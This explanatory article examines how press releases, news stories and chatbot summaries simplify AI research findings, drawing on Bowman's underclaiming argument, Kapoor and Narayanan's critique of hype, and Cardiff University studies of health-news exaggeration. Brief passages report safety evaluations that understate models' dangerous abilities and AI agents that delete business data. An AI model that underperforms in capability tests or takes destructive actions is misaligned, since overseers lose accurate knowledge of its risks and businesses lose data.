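# How simplified press accounts of AI capabilities affect public and policy beliefs about safety

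## How a finding about AI reaches the public and lawmakers

Most people learn what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can and cannot do from news stories, headlines, posts and chatbots rather than from research papers. These accounts are shorter than the papers behind them, so they leave things out. Researchers in computer science, journalism studies and political communication have asked what is left out, and whether these omissions change what the public fears about AI and what governments do about it. The systems in question are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text.

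### From the paper to the legislator

In a hypothetical example, a team tests model X on task Y in 2024 and finds that it fails 40% of the task. The team's paper includes their doubts and the test conditions, such as which version of the model they ran, how they worded the questions and how many tries they allowed.

Researchers are the first to simplify a finding, when they write the abstract. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) collects 44,946 papers from four leading AI conferences. The average paper has 12,263 words and its abstract 177, while the one-line summary that many authors add has about 20. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, papers grew by almost half but abstracts stayed the same length, so they now leave out more. Cautious words such as "might" and "suggest" also became 22.8% rarer, while assertive ones such as "prove" and "outperform" remained about as common as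 before. Jang and colleagues suspect that drafting with language models removes the caution, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

In other fields too, authors seem to express less doubt in a paper's abstract than in its body. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their articles. Authors were more cautious in the discussion section than in the abstract in six of the eight journals; the exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. He used one model and no human check, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

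Next, a university press office writes a release, or a company writes a blog post. These usually leave out the method, and often the caveats about what the study cannot show. The writer also has to give journalists a reason to care, so "model X failed 40% of task Y" may become "leading AI model struggles with task Y". Goldacre (2014) pointed out in *Preventing bad reporting on health research* that much of the exaggeration in British health news was already in the universities' own releases.

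A journalist writing for a general audience has little reason to include the model's name or the test date, so the subject of the story becomes "AI". A headline editor with room for six or so words writes "AI can't do task Y". Readers also judge how much a topic matters by cues such as front-page position and large headlines, according to McCombs in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. People who repost the story may pass on only the headline.

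Summaries lose accuracy partly because they are short and partly because several people rewrite the text in turn. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West separated these two effects in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019). They took 16 medical journal abstracts of about 2,000 characters each and paid online workers to shorten them in a chain. One worker cut the text to 1,000 characters, the next cut that version to 500, and so on down to 64, about the length of a headline. Other workers cut the original abstract straight to each length. At equal length, the summaries from the chain gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. One chain began with a study in which coffee drinkers had more deaths until the researchers accounted for smoking, which reversed the association, and the last summary in that chain contradicted the study's finding.

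When workers in the chain received the best of the earlier summaries, their own summaries preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries of the abstract did, but they preserved the conclusion less well. A good press release might help a journalist in the same way. Unlike the workers, a journalist can also go back to the paper.

Chatbots can now summarize a finding at any point on its way to the public and lawmakers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 chatbot summaries with the scientific texts behind them. For six of the ten models, the summaries were significantly more likely than the texts' abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, and for ChatGPT-4o the odds were about nine times higher. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common. Summaries by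 Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, however, did not differ significantly from the abstracts. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how four AI assistants answered questions about current affairs. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news. The BBC's results, which the EBU could compare with an earlier BBC test, showed signs of improvement, as the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

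Readers remember the gist of a news story and forget most of the rest, often including where they read it. In a legislator's office, an aide may reduce the same story to a line or two in a briefing note, and those lines may repeat the headline's wording. Unlike ordinary readers, though, the office's staff can telephone the researchers, and a committee can invite them to testify. The researchers may then restore the conditions on the finding that were dropped early on.

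### Overclaiming, underclaiming and flattening

Overclaiming means saying that an AI system can do more than the evidence shows. Hype is widespread overclaiming. Underclaiming, a term from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), means saying or implying that AI systems can do less than the evidence shows. If a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, "the model has mastered the task" is an overclaim and "the model cannot do the task" is an underclaim.

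Flattening a finding means dropping its conditions (which model, which task, which date, how often) so that it reads as a general truth, such as "AI fails at task Y." If a newer model fails at only 5% of the task, that sentence understates what the newer model can do. If researchers had instead found that model X passed, "AI can do task Y" would overstate what weaker models can do. Writers can easily flatten a finding in good faith, because they can do it without adding any false details.

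The grammar of a sentence can affect how broadly readers apply a finding. In linguistics, a generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no "some" or "most" in it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine in three forms: as generics ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale, participants rated the generics as applying more broadly, by about a third of a point on average. Laypeople also read the generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A scientist may therefore write "models fail at task Y" with one experiment in mind, and a lay reader may take it as a fact about models in general.

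Restoring the past tense would not necessarily correct the misunderstanding. When the wording changed from generic to past tense, psychologists narrowed their interpretation more than laypeople did, and an earlier study of laypeople alone found no difference between the two wordings. The participants did find past-tense statements slightly more credible, which suggests that careful wording need not reduce readers' trust.

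### Harm from failure and harm from success

People have two different reasons to worry about AI. Reliability risk is harm from AI systems that fail at what people trust them to do, as when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. Capability risk is harm from AI systems that succeed at dangerous tasks or act beyond human control, as when a model helps an attacker find a way into a hospital's computers.

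A single news story can raise one worry about AI and lower another. Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "AI can't spot dangerous drug combinations". A patient whose clinic uses AI for this task has reason to worry more about its mistakes. The same patient may decide that such a clumsy technology can't threaten anyone's computers, and worry less about capability risk. That conclusion is natural but poorly supported, because a failure with prescriptions in 2024 is weak evidence about AI's hacking ability or about the next model. Hype may have the opposite effect by making AI look both reliable and powerful. Bowman warns that understating and overstating AI's abilities can both cause harm.

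If people become more concerned about AI's reliability but less concerned about its capability, a survey that measures only their overall worry about "AI" may show no change.

The frequent claim that language models "cannot know what they know" bears on both kinds of risk. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true. Calibration and abstention would each give users some protection against hallucinations. A model is perfectly calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Readers who gather from a headline that models are capable of neither will expect hallucinations to continue unchecked. They may also come to believe that AI is not intelligent enough to be dangerous.

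### Agenda-setting and framing

Coverage might also shape public priorities even when every sentence in it is accurate. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people and governments think important, rather than on what they think about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the theory in 1972. They quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". According to Weiss's *Agenda-Setting Theory* (2009), McCombs and Shaw asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign what the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much space, time and prominence the voters' news sources gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched their ranking by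 coverage almost perfectly.

A match between the press's and the public's rankings of issues doesn't show which influenced the other. Editors may be following their readers, or an event such as a war may push the same issue up both lists. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who watches what, and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) was an early example. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw reviewed three decades of work in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004) and called the evidence mixed but supportive on the whole. Two of the three had founded the theory, but some of their cases are striking. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while crime was falling. The rise followed the pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers.

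Weaver and colleagues found the best evidence of media influence for issues that do not directly affect most people's lives. If that holds for AI, coverage should influence beliefs about capability risk more than beliefs about reliability risk, because anyone who uses a chatbot can notice its mistakes, while very few people have seen a model break into a computer network.

Framing concerns how a writer presents an issue once it is on the agenda. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. The paper's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 lives, 72% of participants chose it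 over a gamble, compared with 22% when the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die. Similarly, "model X failed 40% of task Y" and "model X completed 60% of task Y" describe the same result without overclaiming or underclaiming, but may leave readers with different impressions.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, applied both theories to AI news from six countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave the most attention to malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning outlets gave the most to its social, economic and environmental harms. Allaham and colleagues advise policymakers to account for such differences when they use the news as a source on risk. The study relied on earlier research for the claim that coverage influences public priorities and did not measure that influence.

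### Four links between a distorted story and a changed law

Simplified press accounts can change AI policy through public opinion only if four conditions hold. The accounts must differ from the research, and readers' understanding must reflect that difference. Readers' beliefs about risk must change as a result, and policy priorities must change in response to those beliefs. Good evidence for one condition can leave the others unproven.

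Content analysis shows what press coverage contains by coding texts according to fixed rules, so that researchers can count and compare the claims in them. To detect distortion, researchers must also code the original papers, as the Cardiff University team did for health news. Case studies that trace one paper through its press release to its headlines give more detail about fewer examples.

To learn whether readers understand a careful account of a study differently from a simplified one, researchers randomly assign participants to read one version or the other, then ask what the study found. Peters and colleagues ran an experiment like this, though on medicine and psychology rather than AI. Counting frames in newspapers cannot replace such experiments. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience, because people interpret what they read through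 ideas they already hold.

A reader can fully understand a story without becoming more or less afraid. Researchers running an experiment on beliefs therefore have to ask participants about reliability risk and capability risk as well as test their comprehension. Preferably they ask again some weeks later, since a shift that fades within the hour is unlikely to affect how people vote. Surveys cover far more people, under natural conditions. But if heavy readers of AI news are more worried than others, the news may have worried them, or they may read more of it because they were already worried. Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show which came first.

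The effect of press coverage on policy is the hardest step to test. Researchers can compare the timing of coverage with the timing of hearings and bills, interview legislators and their staff, or randomly assign officials to receive different briefings. Comparisons of timing can mislead because a single outside event can drive both coverage and policy. A serious AI accident could produce headlines, public alarm and a hearing in the same week, even if none of these caused the others. Coverage can also influence legislators directly. A legislator who reads that "AI can't do task Y" may abandon a bill on dangerous capabilities before public opinion changes, and a study that measured only public opinion would miss this effect.

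## The argument that understating AI endangers safety work

The main case against understating AI is about researchers, not journalists. Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *The Dangers of Underclaiming* for colleagues in natural language processing, the field that builds and tests language models. Several teams in the field had shown that systems with excellent test scores failed when the questions were changed slightly. He thought these results were a useful check on hype, but that many researchers had overcorrected by describing the systems of the time as weaker than they were. Bowman published the paper at a leading conference in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, so all his examples involve much weaker models than today's.

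### Old failures cited as current ones

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems that read a passage and answer questions about it. They wrote a simple program that added a distracting sentence to each passage. The additions fooled many of the best systems but not human readers. F1 measures how closely a system's answers match the correct ones, with a maximum of 100. The best system they tested scored 81 on the ordinary passages and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a model called XLNet scored 89 and 69.

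Bowman points out that in 2020 an award-winning paper still cited Jia and Liang as evidence about "current deep learning systems". A fair citation would have said that the weakness was real but shrinking fast. By then the shortfall from a perfect score on the harder set had fallen from 61 points to 31. The distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for the 2017 system.

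Studies of a model's flaws also tend to appear long after the model itself. Bowman took a random sample of ten such studies from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the study of its flaws was nearly three years, and at another conference later that year it was two. Ten papers is a small sample, but models can improve a great deal during a delay of this length. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a model from 2020, got 96% right.

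Published studies lag behind the newest models for innocent reasons. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often choose an older model to reproduce earlier results. But readers of the recent literature will find the successes of the newest models next to the failures of models two or three years older, and may conclude that the successes are not genuine.

### A claim about meaning, and tests designed for failure

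In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to things outside language. Bowman accepts the argument on that definition of meaning, but the argument cannot be used to predict how well a system will perform tasks that take place entirely in language. A translation program might build a detailed picture of the world from text and use it to translate every sentence. By Bender and Koller's definition, it would still not have learned meaning, however good its translations were.

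Later papers nevertheless cited the argument as though it were evidence that particular models performed poorly. One team used it to justify a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still learn only from text. The claim that models "cannot know what they know" can cause a similar confusion. Philosophical debate about whether a language model knows anything will not settle how well calibrated its answers are.

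Some tests understate ability by design. Researchers ask people to write questions while a model answers them live, reward the writers for questions it gets wrong, and build the test from those questions. The model will score close to zero even if it answers almost everything else correctly. Bowman notes that a careful human could also score 0% on a test made this way, because people often disagree about the right answer. Such tests help researchers find weaknesses, but the raw score is almost useless for judging how capable a model is. Even so, one paper used results from such a test to claim that language models ignore negation.

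Bowman picked his examples to illustrate underclaiming and did not count how many papers cited the same results correctly, so the examples cannot show how common it was. He is also generous in explaining it as a well-meant response to hype. A researcher with a new method to promote gains by making the existing ones look bad, and others may have copied an outdated description from an earlier paper. Journalists also copy earlier descriptions, though they seldom have a rival method to promote.

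### How understatement could cause harm

The first harm Bowman describes is a loss of credibility. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. Researchers warn that the model treats some racial groups unfairly, and add that such models do not really understand language. The company's managers can see that the model sorts applications well enough for their purposes. They decide that the researchers are wrong about what it can do, so they also ignore the warning about bias, which may be correct. They will not discover the mistake from their own experience, because the people harmed are the applicants.

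The second harm is a lack of preparation. Safety research, oversight and regulation all take time, and people are unlikely to start on them if experts keep saying that the technology barely works. The risks Bowman had in mind were job losses, surveillance, misinformation and possibly a catastrophe caused by highly capable AI. He considered none of the arguments for catastrophe conclusive. If those arguments are wrong, he added, an accurate account of AI's abilities would still be useful, because it could free the money now spent on those risks and prevent needless regulation.

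Both mechanisms are plausible, but Bowman offers no data on either. He reports no case of an operator dismissing a valid warning for this reason, or of a government failing to prepare because researchers had understated AI's abilities.

In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton brought a version of the argument to a wider audience in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "is real and dangerous", and accused the first group of ignoring improvements. His main example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had publicized the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4 later answered all the same questions correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on the published examples, and that the models still miss slight variations. That is a reasonable objection to reusing old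 questions, and researchers can test it by writing new ones.

Newton's evidence of harm was weaker. He cited an Amazon security chief who said that daily attempted attacks on the company's systems had risen from about 100 million to 750 million within six or seven months. The figures do not show how much of the rise came from AI, or whether sceptical commentary left anyone less prepared for it. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, conceding that some of the essay was "dead-on" but rejecting its portrait of him. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf refused to choose between the camps, arguing that AI is real and the hype about it is manufactured.

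### From research papers to the press

Bowman says that hype is real and harmful, and probably at its worst in company publicity and the media, so his paper is not evidence that the press understates AI. As an example of media hype, he cites a 2017 Huffington Post headline announcing that Facebook had switched off a robot for inventing a language.

Extending his argument to the press would require evidence that news stories often understate AI and that readers or officials worry less as a result. The effect on worry is far from certain. A reader who learns that chatbots give bad medical advice may want stricter rules for all AI, including the most powerful systems. Officials may get their view of AI from company briefings or their own experts instead of the news.

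The credibility argument also changes when the audience is newspaper readers. Bowman's operator watches a system work every day and knows which researchers said it couldn't. A newspaper reader may have tried a chatbot a few times and is unlikely to remember who made the claim in the headline. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the reader may blame the newspaper or nobody, rather than the researchers.

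Bowman's advice to researchers applies more easily to press accounts. He wants researchers who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. Headlines rarely have room for these details, and many readers learned of a 2025 Apple paper on the limits of reasoning models through reports that AI cannot reason. Bowman proposed no matching rule for successes because, he argued, developers deliberately reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and try to remove its failures, so reports of failure go out of date sooner.

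### The case that hype does more damage

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the press errs mainly by overstating AI. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022) lists common ways reporters make AI look better than it is, such as comparing software to the human brain, repeating phrases from press releases, quoting only people who built the product, and leaving its limitations to the end. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled the list from more than 50 articles in the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat.

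*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced the checklist, gives an example of a story that almost reversed a study's message. In September 2019 CNN reported that AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. According to the post, the underlying study had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert quoted at the end of the CNN story said that this was the real message. Another example is a December 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a company that sold software for grading schoolwork and closed in May 2022. The reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running.

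Kapoor and Narayanan searched 50 articles for hype, so they could not show whether it is more common than understatement. A search of the same articles for claims that AI is useless might have found some too. But their argument also rests on who gains from the error. A company that sells AI has money, press officers and a reason to exaggerate, while few organizations profit from making it look weak. In Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane says that reporters who repeat developers' claims "end up becoming a PR machine themselves". *Against Credulous AI Hype* makes the same complaint about the reports that accompany new models, which it describes as advertising for customers and investors.

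Companies can gain from understating their models' abilities in safety tests. Before releasing a model, the leading developers test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and a weak result makes the release easier to defend. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that they fail to draw out their models' full abilities in these tests and so underestimate the danger. If that is right, a company may understate its models' abilities in its safety reports even while exaggerating them to customers.

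Critics of hype worry most that people will trust AI with work it cannot do reliably. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan gave the example of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that is 70% accurate. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company could use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The agent tests that his team examined did not distinguish between the two. The team found that over about two years, accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He said that companies that had rushed to automate were now discovering the consequences, such as agents that delete business data.

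Kapoor and Narayanan also blame hype for misdirected fear, arguing in 2022 that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow present problems such as bias. Morris (2026), in *VET*, classifies public narratives about AI by their claims about whether it is good or bad, how effective it is, and how fast it will advance. "Hype" and "Doom" narratives both present AI as very powerful but differ on whether the results will be good. She cites a 2023 statement, signed by many leading scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines implied that extinction might be near. She expects such stories to make people overestimate unlikely disasters and reject useful technology, though she did not test this on readers.

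Exaggerating the danger could also lead to bad policy. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against what they call extraordinary government intervention, such as banning the release of certain models before they have caused any harm. They think such bans deprive the public of useful tools and would not stay effective for long, since rivals can match the leading models within months. They would rather governments strengthened society's defences.

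### Where the two sides agree

Neither side wants to replace one exaggeration with the other. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan say they are not AI sceptics and compare AI's likely effects to those of electricity. They were also unimpressed by readers who adopted their views because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, since one product release is poor evidence of where a whole technology is heading.

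Their own tests sometimes give the kind of early warning that Bowman wanted. For *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review process. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The team told Apple a month before publication so it could prepare for a flood of automated submissions. They note that standard tests can also underestimate AI, for instance when an agent fails a task only because a website requires proof that it is human.

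In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing software. They called the announcement "effectively a press release". But they warned readers not to dismiss it, because it added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

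### What each argument predicts

Bowman disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan mainly about whether understating or overstating AI capabilities does more damage. None of them makes formal predictions, but their arguments imply different expectations about readers and policymakers.

| Who | If understatement does more damage | If overstatement does more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of a story about an AI failure | They think AI is weak in general and worry less about capability risk | They check AI's work more carefully and worry no less about capability risk |
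| Readers of a story about AI's great power | They take preparation for stronger AI more seriously | They trust AI products too much, or lose interest in present harms |
| People who use AI at work | They stop believing critics when a system works | They rely on systems that then fail |
| Policymakers | They put off rules for advanced AI after reports of failure | They accept companies' forecasts, and promote AI too eagerly or restrict it too severely |

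Some of these outcomes could occur together, since one official may underrate AI while another buys an unreliable system after reading that it outperforms doctors. If neither kind of story changes beliefs about risk, the two arguments explain little about the influence of the press.

An experiment could count against Bowman's argument, as applied to the press, if reading about an AI failure did not make people less concerned about capability risk. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about overshadowing would be weaker if people who read about extinction remained just as concerned about bias.

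Credibility is harder to test, because people can lose trust in warnings for opposite reasons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Americans who hear that AI will transform their lives but wonder, given their own experience, why it gets so much attention. When the companies building AI warn of catastrophe, critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. Overclaiming would then weaken the same warnings about capability risk that Bowman feared underclaiming would weaken. Researchers who find widespread distrust of such warnings in a survey would need to ask people the reasons for it.

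The two arguments differ most clearly over how policymakers react when AI disappoints. Bowman's argument implies that officials will worry less about advanced AI, as some in the White House appeared to do after the release of GPT-5. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, sees little sign that officials underrate AI. He argues that American policymakers of all parties already assume it will transform the economy, and that even those who complain about its effects "are critics, not skeptics". If he is right, reports of AI's failures have so far done little to lower official expectations.

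## Where exaggeration in health news begins, and whether caveats help

The best evidence on how distortion gets into the news, which neither Bowman nor his critics measured, comes from health research. A team at Cardiff University compared hundreds of scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them. The team also tested two remedies, more careful wording and caveats.

### Comparing papers, press releases and stories

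In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected all 462 press releases on health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper it described and with any coverage in the national news media, which came to 668 stories.

They looked for three kinds of exaggeration in press releases and news stories: giving more direct advice than the paper did, applying a finding about mice to people, and saying that one thing causes another when the study had found only a correlation. If people who drink more wine get cancer more often, the wine may be the cause, but so may something else that wine drinkers have in common.

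For causal claims, the coders placed the main statement in each text on a seven-point scale:

1. no statement about a relationship
2. a statement that there is no relationship
3. correlational: wine "is associated with" cancer
4. ambiguous: wine is "linked to" cancer
5. conditional: wine "might increase" the risk
6. can cause: wine "can increase" the risk
7. causal: wine "increases" the risk

The researchers took the main statement of each press release or news story from its headline and first two sentences, and the main statement of each paper from its abstract and discussion. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its statement scored higher than the paper's.

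The coders used the paper as the baseline, so they did not have to be experts in every field, but they could not catch exaggeration in the paper itself. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of the papers in a later sample of correlational studies already made causal claims. Under this method, a release that repeated such a claim would pass as accurate. Some papers are also too cautious, so a release coded as exaggerated may be right.

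The scale also makes finer distinctions than readers do. The Cardiff team later found that readers do not consistently rank "linked to", "might" and "associated with", though they do see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. When the team counted only changes that readers would notice, the share of 2011 releases with exaggerated causal claims fell from 33% to 19%.

### How much of the exaggeration was already in the release

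On the original scale, 40% of the releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims and 36% exaggerated what animal or cell studies meant for humans. Each percentage covers only the releases to which that kind of exaggeration could apply. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about the study did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The figures were 58% and 17% for advice, and 86% and 10% for claims about humans.

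Sumner and colleagues summarize each pair of percentages as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release, and 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22, after other releases. The ratio of the two is roughly 20. Exaggerated claims were four and a half times as likely after an exaggerated release (81% versus 18%), not 20 times as likely.

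The odds ratio also does not show how much of the exaggeration in the news followed exaggerated releases, but we can estimate this from the number of stories. Of the 92 stories that followed releases with exaggerated causal claims, 81%, or about 75, were exaggerated. Of the 169 stories that followed other releases, 18%, or about 30, were exaggerated. So about 75 of the 105 exaggerated stories, or about 70%, followed an exaggerated release. In the other 30, the exaggeration probably began with a journalist or editor.

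If the 92 stories had followed accurate releases and journalists had exaggerated at the usual rate of 18%, about 17 of them would still have overstated the finding, instead of 75. On that assumption, accurate releases would have prevented a little over half of all the exaggerated stories.

Even this estimate assumes that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but the study shows only that exaggerated releases and exaggerated stories went together. Some papers may be easy for anyone to exaggerate. A reporter who never saw the release about a study of chocolate might make the same mistake as the press officer, or the scientist might have made the stronger claim to both of them. Sumner and colleagues think the releases were the likelier source, partly because of the quotes and study details that appeared in the stories. I would be surprised if they were wrong, but the percentages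 alone don't prove it.

Specialist science reporters objected to the idea that press officers were to blame. The science writer Ed Yong, quoted in The Psychologist, said that journalists should take all the blame for errors in their stories, wherever the errors began. Sumner and colleagues held scientists mainly responsible, rather than press officers, because scientists usually help draft university releases and approve them before they go out.

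The team repeated the comparison twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from eight leading journals, including *Nature* and the *Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from the original 20 universities, dating from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were much the same each time.

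| Causal claims | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases that exaggerated | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Stories that exaggerated, after other releases | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| Exaggerated releases that got coverage | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Other releases that got coverage | 50% | 49% | 56% |

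The result for advice did not hold up in the 2014–15 sample. Stories exaggerated advice slightly less often after an exaggerated release (49%) than after other releases (60%), a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration caused this. If a study finds that chocolate may protect against a disease, a responsible journalist may add a warning not to eat too much of it, which the coders would have had to count as exaggeration.

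The share of relevant university press releases that made exaggerated claims about humans fell from 36% to 21%. Between the two measurements, most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research. Some press officers had apparently not mentioned the mice, to avoid drawing attention to the laboratories, so not all of the earlier exaggeration was an attempt to impress.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

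Press officers might exaggerate because they expect it to get a study into the news. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, was −9 to 22 percentage points, with positive numbers favouring the exaggerated releases. The interval was −6 to 21 points for advice and −13 to 27 for claims about humans.

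Sumner and colleagues did not detect an effect of exaggeration on news coverage, but their study was too small to rule one out. Their data are compatible with no effect, but also with exaggeration raising a release's chance of coverage from 50% to about 70%, which would matter to press officers. A study would need about 800 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven percentage points. This one had 60 with exaggerated causal claims and 122 without. Exaggerated releases may also promote duller papers, in which case exaggeration could be winning coverage that those papers would not otherwise get.

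Later results are mixed. Journal releases that exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), while those that exaggerated causal claims got more, though that difference could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 university releases in which exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. They conclude that exaggeration appears to bring no benefit in coverage, but this evidence is too weak to support that, because a modest benefit is still plausible even though a large one is unlikely.

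Several press officers told the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body that represents medical researchers, that caveats could make journalists less likely to pick up a release, but several journalists said they welcomed them. To test whether caveats reduce coverage, Sumner and colleagues combined the university and journal releases from 2011. Only 14% of the releases on correlational studies had a caveat about cause. Of the releases with a caveat, 63% got coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. When the release had a caveat, 46% of the stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not.

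Those figures suggest that journalists will use a caveat when given one. But a press office may add caveats mainly when it expects a lot of interest, which would make caveats look more popular than they are. Journalists might also start to ignore caveats if every release had one.

### A trial of more careful wording

An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) persuaded nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders to send them health releases before publication. They randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with words such as "may" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could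 show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions. For the control group, they suggested only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Of the 144 releases assigned to the new wording, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested changes to the other 59. Press offices were free to refuse and accepted the changes to 35, so the wording changed in only about a quarter of the 144 releases. They accepted the sentence about cause at the same rate as the wording changes, in 66 of the 111 releases that lacked one.

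As a result, the releases did not differ much between groups. Adams and colleagues analysed the news first by each release's assigned group, and then by what the release contained when it went out.

| In the news | Assigned to the change | Not assigned | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
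| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Comparing the groups as assigned preserves the benefit of randomization, because only chance decided which releases were in which group. The differences were small, and only the one for headlines was statistically significant. That difference came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that received only the new wording.

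The comparison by content shows much larger differences, but it loses the benefit of randomization because press offices decided which suggestions to accept. A careful office may also promote better studies or deal with more careful journalists. The large differences are therefore the same kind of evidence that the earlier studies provided.

However, the two sets of results are compatible. About 40% of releases in the groups assigned a sentence about cause included one, compared with 17% in the other groups. If including the sentence in a release makes a news story 20 points more likely to have one, this 23-point difference in releases should produce a difference of about 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found. The trial was too weak to confirm an effect of that size, but it gives no reason to doubt the effect.

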